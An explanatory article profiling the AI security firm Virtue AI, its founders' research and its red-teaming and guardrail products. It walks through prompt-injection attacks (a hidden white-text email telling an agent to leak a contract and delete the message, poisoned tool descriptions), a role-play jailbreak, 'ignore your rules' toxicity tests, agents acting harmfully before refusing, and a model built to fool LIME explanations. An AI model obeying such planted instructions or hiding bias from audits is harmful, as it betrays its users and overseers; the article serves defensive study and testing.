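# Virtue AI: the AI security company and its four academic founders

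## What is Virtue AI, who founded it, and where does it stand now?

Virtue AI is a San Francisco company that sells software that tests AI systems and protects them while they run. Its early customers came from finance, health care and information technology, and included several of the labs that build the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure* (2025). Four university computer scientists, Bo Li, Dawn Song, Sanmi Koyejo and Carlos Guestrin, founded the company in 2024.

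At the end of 2026, it is unclear whether Virtue AI is still operating, because no public report since October settles the question. Li, Song and Koyejo went to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in June 2026 and took some of the staff with them. In October, Meta said it was letting go of the people it had hired from Virtue AI. By then, Virtue AI had appointed its head of sales, Sohaib Shaikh, as chief executive and announced that it was continuing to operate.

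### What the company sells, by way of a hostile email

Most of Virtue AI's recent products concern *agents*. An agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes actions to complete a task, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. For example, an office employee might give an agent access to her mailbox, her calendar and the company's shared files, and ask it every morning to summarise her new mail and draft replies. A stranger could then send her an email that asks about prices but also contains a line in white type on a white background, telling the agent to find the latest client contract, send it to a given address and delete the email.

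The employee cannot see that line, but the agent reads all of the email's text. The language model inside the agent receives her request and the stranger's email as one run of text, with nothing that reliably marks which words are her instructions. If the model treats the extra line as an instruction, the agent sends the contract. This attack is called *prompt injection*. Somebody plants instructions in a web page, email or file, and an AI system that reads them follows them as if its user had given them.

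The same trick does far less harm to a chatbot, where it mostly spoils an answer. Leiphone's *为什么是 Virtue AI？* (2026), a long Chinese article about the company, adds that the attack is hard to catch because each step an agent takes can look reasonable by itself. Employees open files, attach them, and send and delete mail all day, so only the sequence reveals the theft.

A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a model to break its own rules. Suppose the employee wants a letter that will trick people out of their passwords, which the model's rules forbid. She gets it by asking for a scene in a play where a swindler reads such a letter aloud. Because the attacker is the employee herself, a filter that inspects only incoming mail will miss the attack.

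*Red teaming* means attacking a system on purpose, by hand or automatically, to find its failures before others do. Before the office switches its agent on, a tester could build a copy of the mailbox, fill it with fake contracts, send in several hundred hostile emails that vary in wording and in where they hide the attack, and record which ones make the agent leak a contract. Virtue AI sells software that runs such attacks continuously. The customer receives a list of failures, but the tests can't prove that the agent is safe, since an agent that withstands three hundred emails may fail on the next one.

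This is the case for also having a *guardrail*, a separate filter that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags or blocks violations. In the office, it could scan the stranger's email before the agent reads it, check the drafted reply for confidential material, or stop the agent from sending a contract to an unfamiliar address until it has checked that action against the company's rules. Only the last check is specific to agents, and Virtue AI has sold agent guardrails as a separate product since at least 2025. A rule strict enough to stop the theft may also stop the employee when she really does want to send a client his contract. A guardrail's *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs or actions that it wrongly flags, and if that rate is high, busy people will look for ways around the guardrail.

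Both kinds of product depend on a company knowing where its agents are, which it often doesn't. In June 2026, Virtue AI released a tool for finding agents that employees run without approval, according to SiliconANGLE's *Virtue AI pulls the rug out* (2026).

### The founders and their reasons

Li, of the University of Illinois, became chief executive. Song, of the University of California, Berkeley, joined the board as a director. The other two founders came from Stanford. Koyejo was chief responsible AI officer and Guestrin was chief scientist. Lightspeed, one of the company's two lead investors, lists these titles and the founding year on its page *Virtue AI*. The page still lists Li as chief executive, so it is useful for the founders' original roles but unreliable for who holds them now.

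Song was the best known of the four founders. 机器之心's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta* (2026), a Chinese report on her move to Meta, describes her as the world's most cited scholar in computer security, based on a ranking by the academic database AMiner. She is a MacArthur fellow and helps direct a Berkeley research centre on decentralised intelligence. She had founded Oasis Labs before Virtue AI. Li's honours before 2024 included a Sloan fellowship and a place on *MIT Technology Review*'s list of innovators under 35.

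In its funding announcement, Virtue AI credited its four founders with more than 80 combined years of research in AI safety and security. That averages over twenty years each, so the total must include a lot of older work on software security and machine learning in general. Song's paper on dynamic taint analysis, a way of tracking untrusted data as it moves through a running program, dates from 2005. Axios more modestly called the founders academics who had studied AI for decades.

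The founders said they started the company because businesses could either deploy AI quickly and accept the risk or add cumbersome safety measures that severely slowed the work. Li said the team kept seeing the same problems across companies: poor evaluation methods, inefficient guardrails, and manual checks that delayed every release. Virtue AI sells fast automated checks, so it has a commercial interest in describing the problem this way.

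Axios's example is more informative because it shows how broadly the founders defined the problem. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about a discount for bereaved travellers, and the airline had to honour it. Axios counted this among the preventable "security breaches" that moved the founders to act, although nobody had attacked the chatbot. Virtue AI has treated such errors as part of its business from the beginning, alongside attacks like the hostile email. Its early list of risks to test for included false answers, privacy leaks, jailbreaks and prompt injection.

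### Money and staff

In April 2025 the company announced $30 million of funding across its seed round (the first substantial outside money a start-up raises) and its Series A, the round that usually follows. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Walden Catalyst Ventures led the funding. Prosperity7, Factory and Osage University Partners also took part, as did three individual investors, Amarjit Gill, Chris Re and Lip-Bu Tan, the founding managing partner of Walden Catalyst.

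The split of the $30 million between the two rounds is not public, and the reported dates of the rounds do not quite agree. Lightspeed dates a seed investment to 2025, while Virtue AI has since referred to its "2024 Series A funding". The funding was announced in April 2025, but the rounds may have taken place earlier.

The company had 20 people at that point, and Li planned to have around 50 by the end of the year, hiring for business development and machine learning. Its named customers already included Uber and the software company Glean. It is unclear whether the company reached 50 people. The only other figure, 44 employees, comes from Built In LA's *Virtue AI*, an undated job board listing. The listing is presumably more recent, because it advertises coverage of more than 100 languages and the company claimed 90 in April 2025. But a job board's headcount is weak evidence, and it shows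 at most that the company had roughly doubled in size.

By January 2026 the company counted Nvidia, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among its users, according to SiliconANGLE's *Virtue AI debuts AgentSuite platform to help enterprises secure AI agents* (2026). It was also hiring managers from larger software firms. Daniel Le became chief financial officer early in the year, after running finance at dbt Labs and, before that, finance and operations at Zoom. Shaikh joined in April to head sales, after more than eight years at C3 AI.

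### Meta hires the team

Meta was a Virtue AI customer before it hired Li's team. Leiphone, whose account gives the team's side, reported in July 2026 that the companies began with a commercial partnership in which Virtue AI had to prove that its product was useful to a firm with many security engineers of its own. After Meta had used the product for some time, its interest shifted from the tools to the people who had made them. According to Leiphone, Li's team was drawn by Meta's plan for personalised agents, which would act for individual users across products that reach billions.

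Other companies had also expressed interest, though Leiphone did not name them. The team considered how free its members would be to do research, whether they could stay together, what would happen to the product, and what they owed existing customers. Above all, they asked whether they would influence Meta's central systems or have only a marginal role. They chose Meta as the best fit for what they had built. The first American report of the hiring covers none of this, so Leiphone is the only source for the customer relationship and the other companies' interest.

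That first report was Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, on 25 June 2026, two days after Virtue AI launched its tool for finding unapproved agents. According to an internal Meta post seen by Axios, Li, Song and Koyejo were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI division, along with other members of the Virtue AI team. Li and Song would report to Nat Friedman, an executive there, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, who heads FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory. Song's title was vice president of AI research, as Jungco (2026) also noted in *Meta's New AI Research Chief Says AI Agents Must Prove Real Value*. Neither the number of staff who went with the founders nor the terms of the arrangement became public.

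Axios described Meta's deal with Virtue AI as a team hire and compared it to Meta's recruitment in March of the founders and staff of Dreamer, a start-up that helped people build agents. Some accounts call the deal an acquisition, including Leiphone's headline, although the Leiphone article itself compares it to the team purchases common in Silicon Valley. A team hire brings over the people without the products, contracts and debts that come with an acquisition. Later events at Virtue AI support Axios's description. Meta may still have paid the company or its investors something, or licensed its software, but the terms are undisclosed.

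Virtue AI continued operating. In the summer of 2026 it issued an undated notice, *Virtue AI announces leadership transition to drive its mission forward*, naming Shaikh chief executive and keeping Le as chief financial and operating officer. The company confirmed that Li and Koyejo were leaving. It also claimed 600 percent growth in a year, without specifying what had grown or from what base. The notice does not mention Meta, Song or Guestrin.

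### The departure from Meta

On 2 October 2026, Meta spokesman Andy Stone told the news site Semafor that Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI. He cited clashing work styles, according to *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026). "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned," Stone said. He added that Meta Superintelligence Labs remained focused on AI safety, alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) and the risks of the most advanced models.

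Gold put the stay at four months. *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속"* (전, 2026), a Korean report based on Semafor's, put it at a little over three, which is closer to the fourteen weeks between the two announcements.

Stone's explanation is vague and comes from only one side. Clashing work styles might mean a disagreement over pace, publishing research, or who could hold back a product, and no account by the founders has surfaced. In July, Leiphone had reported doubts about research freedom and real influence, and such problems could cause an arrangement like this to fail. But those doubts predate the move, and nothing public connects them to its end.

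It is also unclear exactly whom the decision covered. Meta referred to the hired employees as a group, which on a plain reading includes all three founders. The Korean report named Li, Song and Koyejo as the June hires and still described Song as a Berkeley professor. No list of those who left is public, and there is no sign of whether Li or Koyejo has returned to Virtue AI or whether Song ever gave up her seat on its board.

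Guestrin's role is the least clear of the four founders'. Axios did not name him among the founders joining Meta, and Virtue AI did not name him among the departures it confirmed that summer, which might suggest that he stayed. But the January 2026 blog post launching the company's agent-security platform listed Li, Song and Koyejo as co-founders and not him, so he may have stepped back from daily work there well before Meta recruited the others. Lightspeed's page still lists him as chief scientist, but it also still lists the chief executive, who has left.

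## What did the founders' research show?

The founders work on trustworthy machine learning, which is research on whether learning systems are robust, private, fair, secure and understandable, as well as accurate. Five of their papers, published between 2016 and 2023, cover most of these topics, and all five deal in some way with what an ordinary test score doesn't measure. Li, Song and Koyejo wrote the last one together, while Guestrin's contribution came earlier and from a different group.

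### Stickers on a stop sign

By 2017, researchers knew that small changes to a digital image, often invisible to a person, could make an image classifier give a wrong answer. They call such an altered input an *adversarial example*. It was less clear whether such changes would work on real objects, because distance, angle and light vary and a camera might not pick up faint alterations. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, including Li and Song, tested this on road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017).

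The team built a classifier that recognised 17 common American signs and got 91 percent of its test images right. They then computed a pattern of black and white stickers that would make the classifier label a stop sign as "speed limit 45" from many viewpoints. The stickers looked like graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring.

In the laboratory, the researchers photographed the altered stop sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away, and the classifier read it as a speed limit sign every time. They also filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour, and the classifier made the same mistake in 84.8 percent of the frames they sampled. Similar stickers fooled a second classifier, trained largely on German signs, in 80 percent of the laboratory pictures and 87.5 percent of the video frames. The researchers counted an image as a success only if the classifier had read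 the clean sign correctly under the same conditions, so ordinary errors did not inflate these rates.

The perfect laboratory score is weaker evidence than it seems. It is based on 15 pictures, and from one position the classifier gave the speed limit a probability of 37 percent and the stop sign 31 percent. The researchers also had full access to the classifiers' internals and cropped every picture by hand. When they cropped more roughly, the rates fell to 70 percent for the first classifier and 60 percent for the second, although both still usually failed to identify the stop sign.

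A bigger limit is that these classifiers only had to name a sign in a picture they were given. A car's vision system must first find the sign in the whole scene, a task called detection. Another group had reported that the detectors of the time resisted such attacks. Eykholt and colleagues responded that an improved version of their method fooled a detector. They showed that the attack works on physical objects, but they never tried it on a self-driving car's own software.

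### Secrets in the training data

Song worked on privacy with Nicholas Carlini and others. A language model's training text may contain somebody's credit card number. Ideally the model would learn how English works without memorizing the number, which doesn't help it predict other text. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) developed a way to measure whether a model has memorized such details.

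Their method is to plant a made-up secret in the training data, train the model, and then rank every possible secret of the same form by how probable the model finds it. They define the secret's *exposure* as

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

In one experiment, they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news. After training, the planted number ranked first among the billion possible nine-digit numbers. Log₂ of a billion is about 30 and log₂ of 1 is 0, so its exposure was about 30, the highest possible. If it had ranked thousandth, its exposure would have been about 20. A number that wasn't in the training data would typically rank in the middle, with an exposure of 1. The second-ranked number differed from the planted number by a single digit, but the model gave the planted number about 15 times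 the probability.

An attacker could recover secrets with high exposure. In tests with about a billion possible secrets, extraction always worked when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. The team then tested secrets that nobody had planted, using emails from the energy company Enron that a US regulator had released. They trained separate models on individual employees' emails and recovered three of ten credit card and social security numbers.

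The model began to memorise the secret in its first pass through the data, and exposure peaked when the model was at its best on new text. This suggests the cause was not overtraining, where a model trains for so long on the same data that it gets worse at handling new text. Standard remedies for overtraining also made no difference. The defence that worked was *differential privacy*, a way of training that caps the influence of each example and adds random noise. It cut the exposure from 31 to roughly 3 or less.

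That protection raised the model's prediction error by over 40 percent when it came with a strong mathematical guarantee of privacy. Looser settings kept the increase to about 10 percent and still stopped the extraction, but their formal guarantee was too weak to be meaningful. Training also took 10 to 100 times as long.

An early use of the method was to test Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email and was trained on the mail of millions of users. Phrases planted very rarely had no measurable effect on it. A phrase planted 10,000 times became about 1,000 times as probable as a random alternative, which was still not probable enough to extract. These tests only cover secrets whose form the tester knows in advance, such as a nine-digit number, so a low exposure doesn't rule out other kinds of leaks.

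### Explaining a single prediction

Guestrin, then at the University of Washington, studied how a person can tell whether a model is right for good reasons. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, a method that explains one prediction at a time without needing access to the model's internals.

Suppose a classifier labels an online post as being about atheism. LIME makes thousands of copies of the post with random words deleted and records the classifier's answer for each copy. It then fits a simple formula to those answers, in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Copies that resemble the original post count for more. In symbols, LIME looks for the formula *g* that minimises

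Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²,

where *f(z)* is the classifier's answer for copy *z* and *π(z)* is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets less like the original. LIME also limits the formula to a few words, so that a person can read it. Those words and their weights are the explanation. For a photograph, the method greys out patches of the image instead of deleting words.

The classifier in the atheism example was real, and it sorted posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 percent accuracy. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. On ordinary websites about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3 percent. A version trained on cleaned data scored lower on the original test, at 88.6 percent, but reached 69 percent on the websites. Choosing by test score would therefore have favored the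 worse classifier. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning usually picked the better one after seeing the explanations.

In another study, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted patches of snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample was small and there was no comparison group, so some students may have grown suspicious simply because they were asked the same questions twice. Even so, the rise from 12 to 25 is hard to explain without the highlighted snow.

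Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that LIME can't explain some model behaviour. If a model calls every sepia photograph "retro", greying out patches won't reveal why. A simple formula may also fit badly if the model's behaviour is complicated even for inputs very close to the original.

Later criticism of LIME has centred on its random copies. Two runs use different copies, so they can produce different explanations of the same prediction. The copies also differ from real posts, which don't have random words missing. Someone who wanted to hide a model's bias could build the model to detect such copies and give unbiased predictions on them, and LIME would then report innocent reasons. LIME is therefore a good way to notice a problem in a model, but an explanation that shows no problem is weak evidence that the model has none.

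Also in 2016, Guestrin and Tianqi Chen published XGBoost, a program that makes predictions by combining many small decision trees. It became a standard tool for data in tables.

### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

Koyejo's best-known paper questions the claim that large language models gain some abilities suddenly and unpredictably as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In published graphs, scores on some tasks stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply. This worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might appear the same way.

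Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule could produce such jumps. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it earns the point with probability *p*¹⁰. Counting the wrong tokens gives a very different picture of the same models:

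| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 adds only 11 percentage points to the all-or-nothing score, while the smaller step from 0.80 to 0.95 adds another 49. Small tests make the effect worse. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest model would usually score exactly zero and seem to have no ability. Real tokens aren't independent, as the authors noted, but the approximation reproduced the shape of the published curves.

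Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, using multiplication and addition problems. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong digits, and with more test questions even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities Wei had listed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They then produced artificial "emergent abilities" in small image models by choosing harsh scoring rules. The work received an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference.

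The paper claims only that the reported emergent abilities might be a mirage, and explicitly does not claim that language models can't have any. Koyejo put it more strongly in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, saying that the transition "is much more predictable than people give it credit for". Wei answered that only the right answer matters in arithmetic, so an all-or-nothing score is proper. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University objected that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which scores will jump, or when. This objection is serious if the aim is to foresee a dangerous ability, because smooth single-token scores help only if someone knows which ones to track.

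The strongest experimental reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models and compared them by *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. On four of twelve test sets, including school and professional exams and mathematical word problems, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. For the exams, the researchers also tracked the probability that a model gave to the right answer, which can change smoothly, and found the same turning point.

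This evidence weakens the claim of predictability more than the claim of smoothness. Scores climbed gradually past the threshold, but a researcher who had seen only models with a loss above 2.2 would have had little reason to expect any improvement. The Brier score, a second smooth measure, offers some support for Koyejo's side because it was already changing before the threshold, though Du and colleagues argued that this need not reflect real progress on the task.

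Other researchers have since found abrupt changes inside single training runs. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted at the same time. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says jumps can also appear as a split between training runs that differ only in their random starting point. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that scoring rules explain some of the reported jumps but not others. It is still an open question which of the unexplained jumps reflect a real change in a model's internal workings.

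### DecodingTrust and its successors

In 2023, Li, Song and Koyejo took part in a much broader test of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long superseded. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, examined the models on eight dimensions:

- toxicity, or abusive language;
- stereotype bias;
- adversarial robustness, tested with deliberately altered text;
- out-of-distribution robustness, tested with unfamiliar styles and events too recent for the training data;
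- robustness to adversarial demonstrations, which are misleading worked examples in the prompt;
- privacy;
- machine ethics, here the ability to recognise immoral behaviour;
- fairness between groups of people.

GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 on standard tests, but it was more vulnerable to misleading instructions. The toxicity results show both effects. The researchers had each model continue 1,200 harmless text openings, 25 times each. With ordinary instructions, GPT-3.5 produced at least one toxic continuation for 1.2 percent of the openings, and GPT-4 for 0.3 percent. When the instructions told the models to ignore their rules and be offensive, the figures rose to 99 and 100 percent.

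A model fails if even one text in a set of 25 is toxic, so these percentages can't distinguish between two models that both fail almost every time. The average toxicity score of the worst text in each set is more informative. Under the hostile instructions, it was 0.76 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 did worse here because it follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. GPT-4 also did worse when instructions pushed the models towards stereotypes, which fits this explanation, but the researchers did not test it separately. Misleading patterns in the worked examples, however, fooled GPT-3.5 more often, and GPT-4 was generally better at protecting personal details mentioned earlier in a conversation.

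The privacy tests also showed that commercial models could memorise data, a problem Song had studied in tiny research models in 2018. Both models could reproduce email addresses from the Enron collection, and giving them the address's domain could make extraction up to 100 times more accurate.

*From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of research on trustworthy language technology, counts DecodingTrust among the first broad evaluations of proprietary models. It also notes that such benchmarks measure models at a single point in time. DecodingTrust tested versions from March 2023, so its scores don't show how trustworthy current models are.

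In *MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Li and Song extended the approach to models that handle both pictures and text. They tested safety, false content, fairness, privacy and two kinds of robustness. No model averaged 50 percent on the tests for false content, partly because the researchers had picked questions that other models had done badly on. In the privacy tests, GPT-4o、given recent street photographs, named the right country 98 percent of the time, the city 60 percent and the American postcode 27 percent. Models rarely refused such requests.

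Xu and colleagues also found that refusals are a poor measure of safety. The image generator DALL·E 2 accepted disguised harmful requests more often than plain ones (88 percent against 62 percent), but it produced harmful pictures for a smaller share of the disguised requests (7 percent against 13 percent).

The 2026 successor, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, deals with agents and lists Virtue AI among the affiliations of Li, Song and Koyejo. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and an automated attacker that tries to make an agent do harm in them. The scoring is based on what happened, for example whether money left the account, not on what the agent wrote. This matters because some agents carried out a harmful action and only afterwards refused to do it.

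The benchmark contains 3,876 attack tasks. Some are prompt injections by an outsider, like the hostile email, and in others the user is the attacker. Agents built with Google's development kit were the most vulnerable to outsiders, who succeeded in 55.7 percent of attempts. Malicious users succeeded most often against the open-source agent OpenClaw running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at a rate of 59.6 percent. Even the most resistant agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, failed about a quarter of the time. Email, messaging and calendars were easier to exploit than payment services, where agents often ignored even obvious planted instructions.

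These rates are for strong attacks, which the team had refined against a stand-in agent and then reviewed by hand. An office that receives ordinary spam should expect far fewer failures. Chen and colleagues concluded that safety instructions in an agent's prompt are not enough, and that strong protection needs additional measures such as external guardrails. The results support the first point, since agents with such instructions still failed often. The attack rates alone do not show how much an external guardrail, the kind of product Virtue AI sells, would help.

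## What do Virtue AI's products do, and how well are its claims supported?

Virtue AI sells products for each stage of deploying an AI agent, from testing it with attacks before release to logging its actions in use. Most of the published figures on how well these products work come from the company or its distributors, and the founders' academic papers provide only indirect evidence.

### Attacking the agent before release

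VirtueRed automates red teaming of language models. According to Virtue AI's *VirtueRed Usage Guide*, the customer either installs a small program that links its own model to Virtue AI's platform, or enters the access details for a model from a provider such as OpenAI. The customer then chooses tests from a menu, and VirtueRed sends the test prompts, collects the answers, and produces a summary report and a file of all the failures. The tests cover privacy, bias, false answers, attempts to turn a company's chatbot against its own brand, and over-caution, where a model refuses harmless requests.

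Agents need a different kind of test because the harm comes from their actions. AgentSuite, which the company launched in January 2026, therefore includes a version of VirtueRed with over 100 attack strategies and more than 30 simulated environments. In March, Virtue AI (2026) followed it with Agent ForgingGround, which simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Salesforce. The office could connect its agent to the simulated Gmail, plant the hostile email, and check whether the agent had sent out the contract. It could then change the agent's settings and repeat the same attack.

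ForgingGround closely resembles DTap, the founders' 2026 benchmark for agents, which also simulates more than 50 services and evaluates attacks by their effects. The two probably share some work, but the product announcement doesn't mention the benchmark. DTap's results show that this kind of testing finds many failures, but not how many ForgingGround finds or misses.

### Where the risk categories come from

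VirtueRed sorts many of its tests by law or policy, such as the EU's AI Act. The best public account of this approach is AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark by Li, Song and others. Its lead authors did the work as interns at Virtue AI.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* bases its risk categories on written rules instead of the researchers' own ideas about harm. The researchers collected eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 company policies from nine leading AI developers. They extracted the risks each document explicitly named and organized them into a hierarchy, with four broad areas at the top and 314 narrow categories at the bottom. One of the most extensive earlier benchmarks had covered only 71 percent of the risks in such rules.

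AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts, which ask a model for things that the categories forbid. A second language model, originally GPT-4o, grades the answers. A refusal earns 1, an answer that does what the prompt asked earns 0, and an ambiguous answer earns 0.5. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, published these scores from the October 2025 release:

| Model | Average of the four areas | System and operational risks |
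|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Newer models have since replaced all of these. Every model except GPT-5 did worst on system and operational risks, which include cyberattacks and unsafe automated decisions.

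A high score means that a model refuses direct requests for something forbidden. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would score a perfect 1. *RefusalBench* (2026) shows that refusal rates can mislead. Among 18 leading models, Grok 4.20 was the best at distinguishing requests by risk level but ranked only seventh by how often it refused. Nine of the models hedged and then partly helped with requests that could serve good or bad ends, which a count of refusals can't detect. AIR-Bench's half points may catch some of those answers.

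*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) credits AIR 2024 with making clear whose rules define harm, but criticises it for testing a fixed set of risks through single exchanges with a model on its own. These limits make AIR 2024 less useful to the office, whose agent reads email from strangers and makes a series of tool calls.

Some of VirtueRed's labels match AIR-Bench's word for word, including "Bioweapons/Viruses/Gain-of-function". These matches and the interns' role make it likely that the company built its regulation tests on the benchmark, although the usage guide never names AIR-Bench.

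The legal labels also call for some caution. The guide puts gambling, payday lending and pyramid schemes under Article 7 of the AI Act, which sets out how the European Commission may change the list of high-risk uses. Passing all of those tests would not show that a model's owner complies with the law.

### Watching the agent at work

Once the agent is running, VirtueGuard screens the text going in and out. If a user asks for a phishing email that impersonates a bank, VirtueGuard flags the request, lists the categories it falls under (non-violent crime and privacy, for example) and adds a short explanation. The customer's software can then block the request. Another product, VirtueAgent, from 2025, interprets a company's own policies and the relevant regulations, work that staff would otherwise do by hand.

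AgentSuite adds protection for the agent's tools and actions. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Agents read a written description of each tool to learn what it does, and an attacker can hide instructions there, just as in an email. The description of a malicious calendar tool, for instance, might include an instruction to attach the user's latest contract to every invitation. A component called MCPGuard looks for such instructions and for known weaknesses in the tool's code. SiliconANGLE (2026) gives the example of an instruction to disclose the agent's training data.

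The Unified Agent Gateway sits between an agent and all its tools, so that a company can enforce its rules in one place. Access controls might let the agent read the calendar but not the payroll, and audit logs keep a record for investigators. The gateway can't control or log an agent that reaches its tools by another route, which is one reason to look for agents that employees run without approval.

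The remaining part, ActionGuard, checks sequences of actions. Suppose the office requires a manager's approval for any payment above $1,000, and its agent pays the same supplier $900 ten times in an afternoon. Each payment is below the limit, but together they total $9,000 without approval. The theft of the contract also can't be identified from the current action alone. A filter needs a history of what the agent has read and done to determine where the attachment came from and whether the employee asked for it.

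It also has to act in time. The January release, *Virtue AI introduces first end-to-end security platform for enterprise AI agents*, says AgentSuite can prevent forbidden actions, but describes ActionGuard itself as "alerting users" to them. An alert that arrives after the agent has sent the contract can't prevent the theft, though it can help with the investigation.

### How a guardrail can check a sequence

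Virtue AI has not published how ActionGuard works, but Li's research group has published a method for the same problem. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) describes a guardrail that is itself an agent. It uses GPT-4o to turn long policy documents into short rules that a computer can check, such as "the agent may delete a record only after the user has confirmed". It then groups the rules by the action they govern, so an attempt to send an email triggers only the rules about sending.

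When the protected agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent searches the history and the current web page to establish the relevant facts. Has the user confirmed? Is the file confidential? It then compares two possibilities, one where the agent takes the action and one where it doesn't. Each gets a probability proportional to

exp(Σ θᵣ · 1[rule r holds]),

where *θᵣ* is the weight of rule *r*, learned from examples, and the bracket is 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it doesn't. ShieldAgent allows the action if

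P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε,

where the customer sets the threshold *ε*.

Suppose the office has two rules, with made-up weights. "Send files to strangers only if the user asked" has weight 2, and "never send confidential files outside" has weight 1. The employee did not ask, and the contract is confidential, so sending it breaks both rules and scores exp(0) = 1. Not sending it keeps both and scores exp(3), or about 20. That gives sending a probability of about 5 percent and not sending about 95 percent. The difference, −0.9, is far below a threshold of zero, so the email is blocked. If the employee had asked to send a harmless brochure, both rules would hold either way, the difference would be zero, and the email would go out. Weights are useful because the rules GPT-4o extracts are sometimes wrong, and treating them all as absolute would cause many false alarms.

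The researchers tested ShieldAgent on about 3,100 recorded agent runs in six web environments, including a shop, a code-hosting site and a customer database. They had attacked the agents through either the agents' memory or the web pages the agents visited. ShieldAgent judged about 91 percent of the runs correctly, identified 90.1 percent of the broken rules, and wrongly flagged 4.8 percent of safe runs. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o about every rule in turn, it judged 82 percent of the runs correctly and wrongly flagged about 17 percent of safe runs.

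The results were less reassuring when ShieldAgent advised an agent during its work. On the code-hosting site, the share of successfully completed tasks that also obeyed the policies rose from 23 to 51 percent, so about half still broke a rule. ShieldAgent also took 31 to 34 seconds per run, less than half as long as the rule-by-rule method but far too slow for a filter that must approve each click without a noticeable delay.

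Virtue AI partly funded the ShieldAgent research, and both VirtueAgent and ActionGuard resemble parts of it. But none of the company's product announcements mention ShieldAgent, so its test results can't be treated as results for VirtueAgent or ActionGuard.

### The company's figures

Virtue AI's own claims are easy to date but hard to check.

| Date | Claim | Published support |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | VirtueRed covers over 320 risk categories | An undated guide lists categories, with headings that add up to 563 |
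| April 2025 | VirtueGuard is "over 30 times faster" and 40–50% better | No rival or test set named |
| July 2025 | VirtueGuard takes 8 milliseconds and beats Amazon's and Microsoft's filters | Rivals named, but no test set |
| January 2026 | VirtueRed covers over 1,000 risk categories | No list given with the claim |
| March 2026 | Over 1,000 red-teaming algorithms | No list given with the claim |

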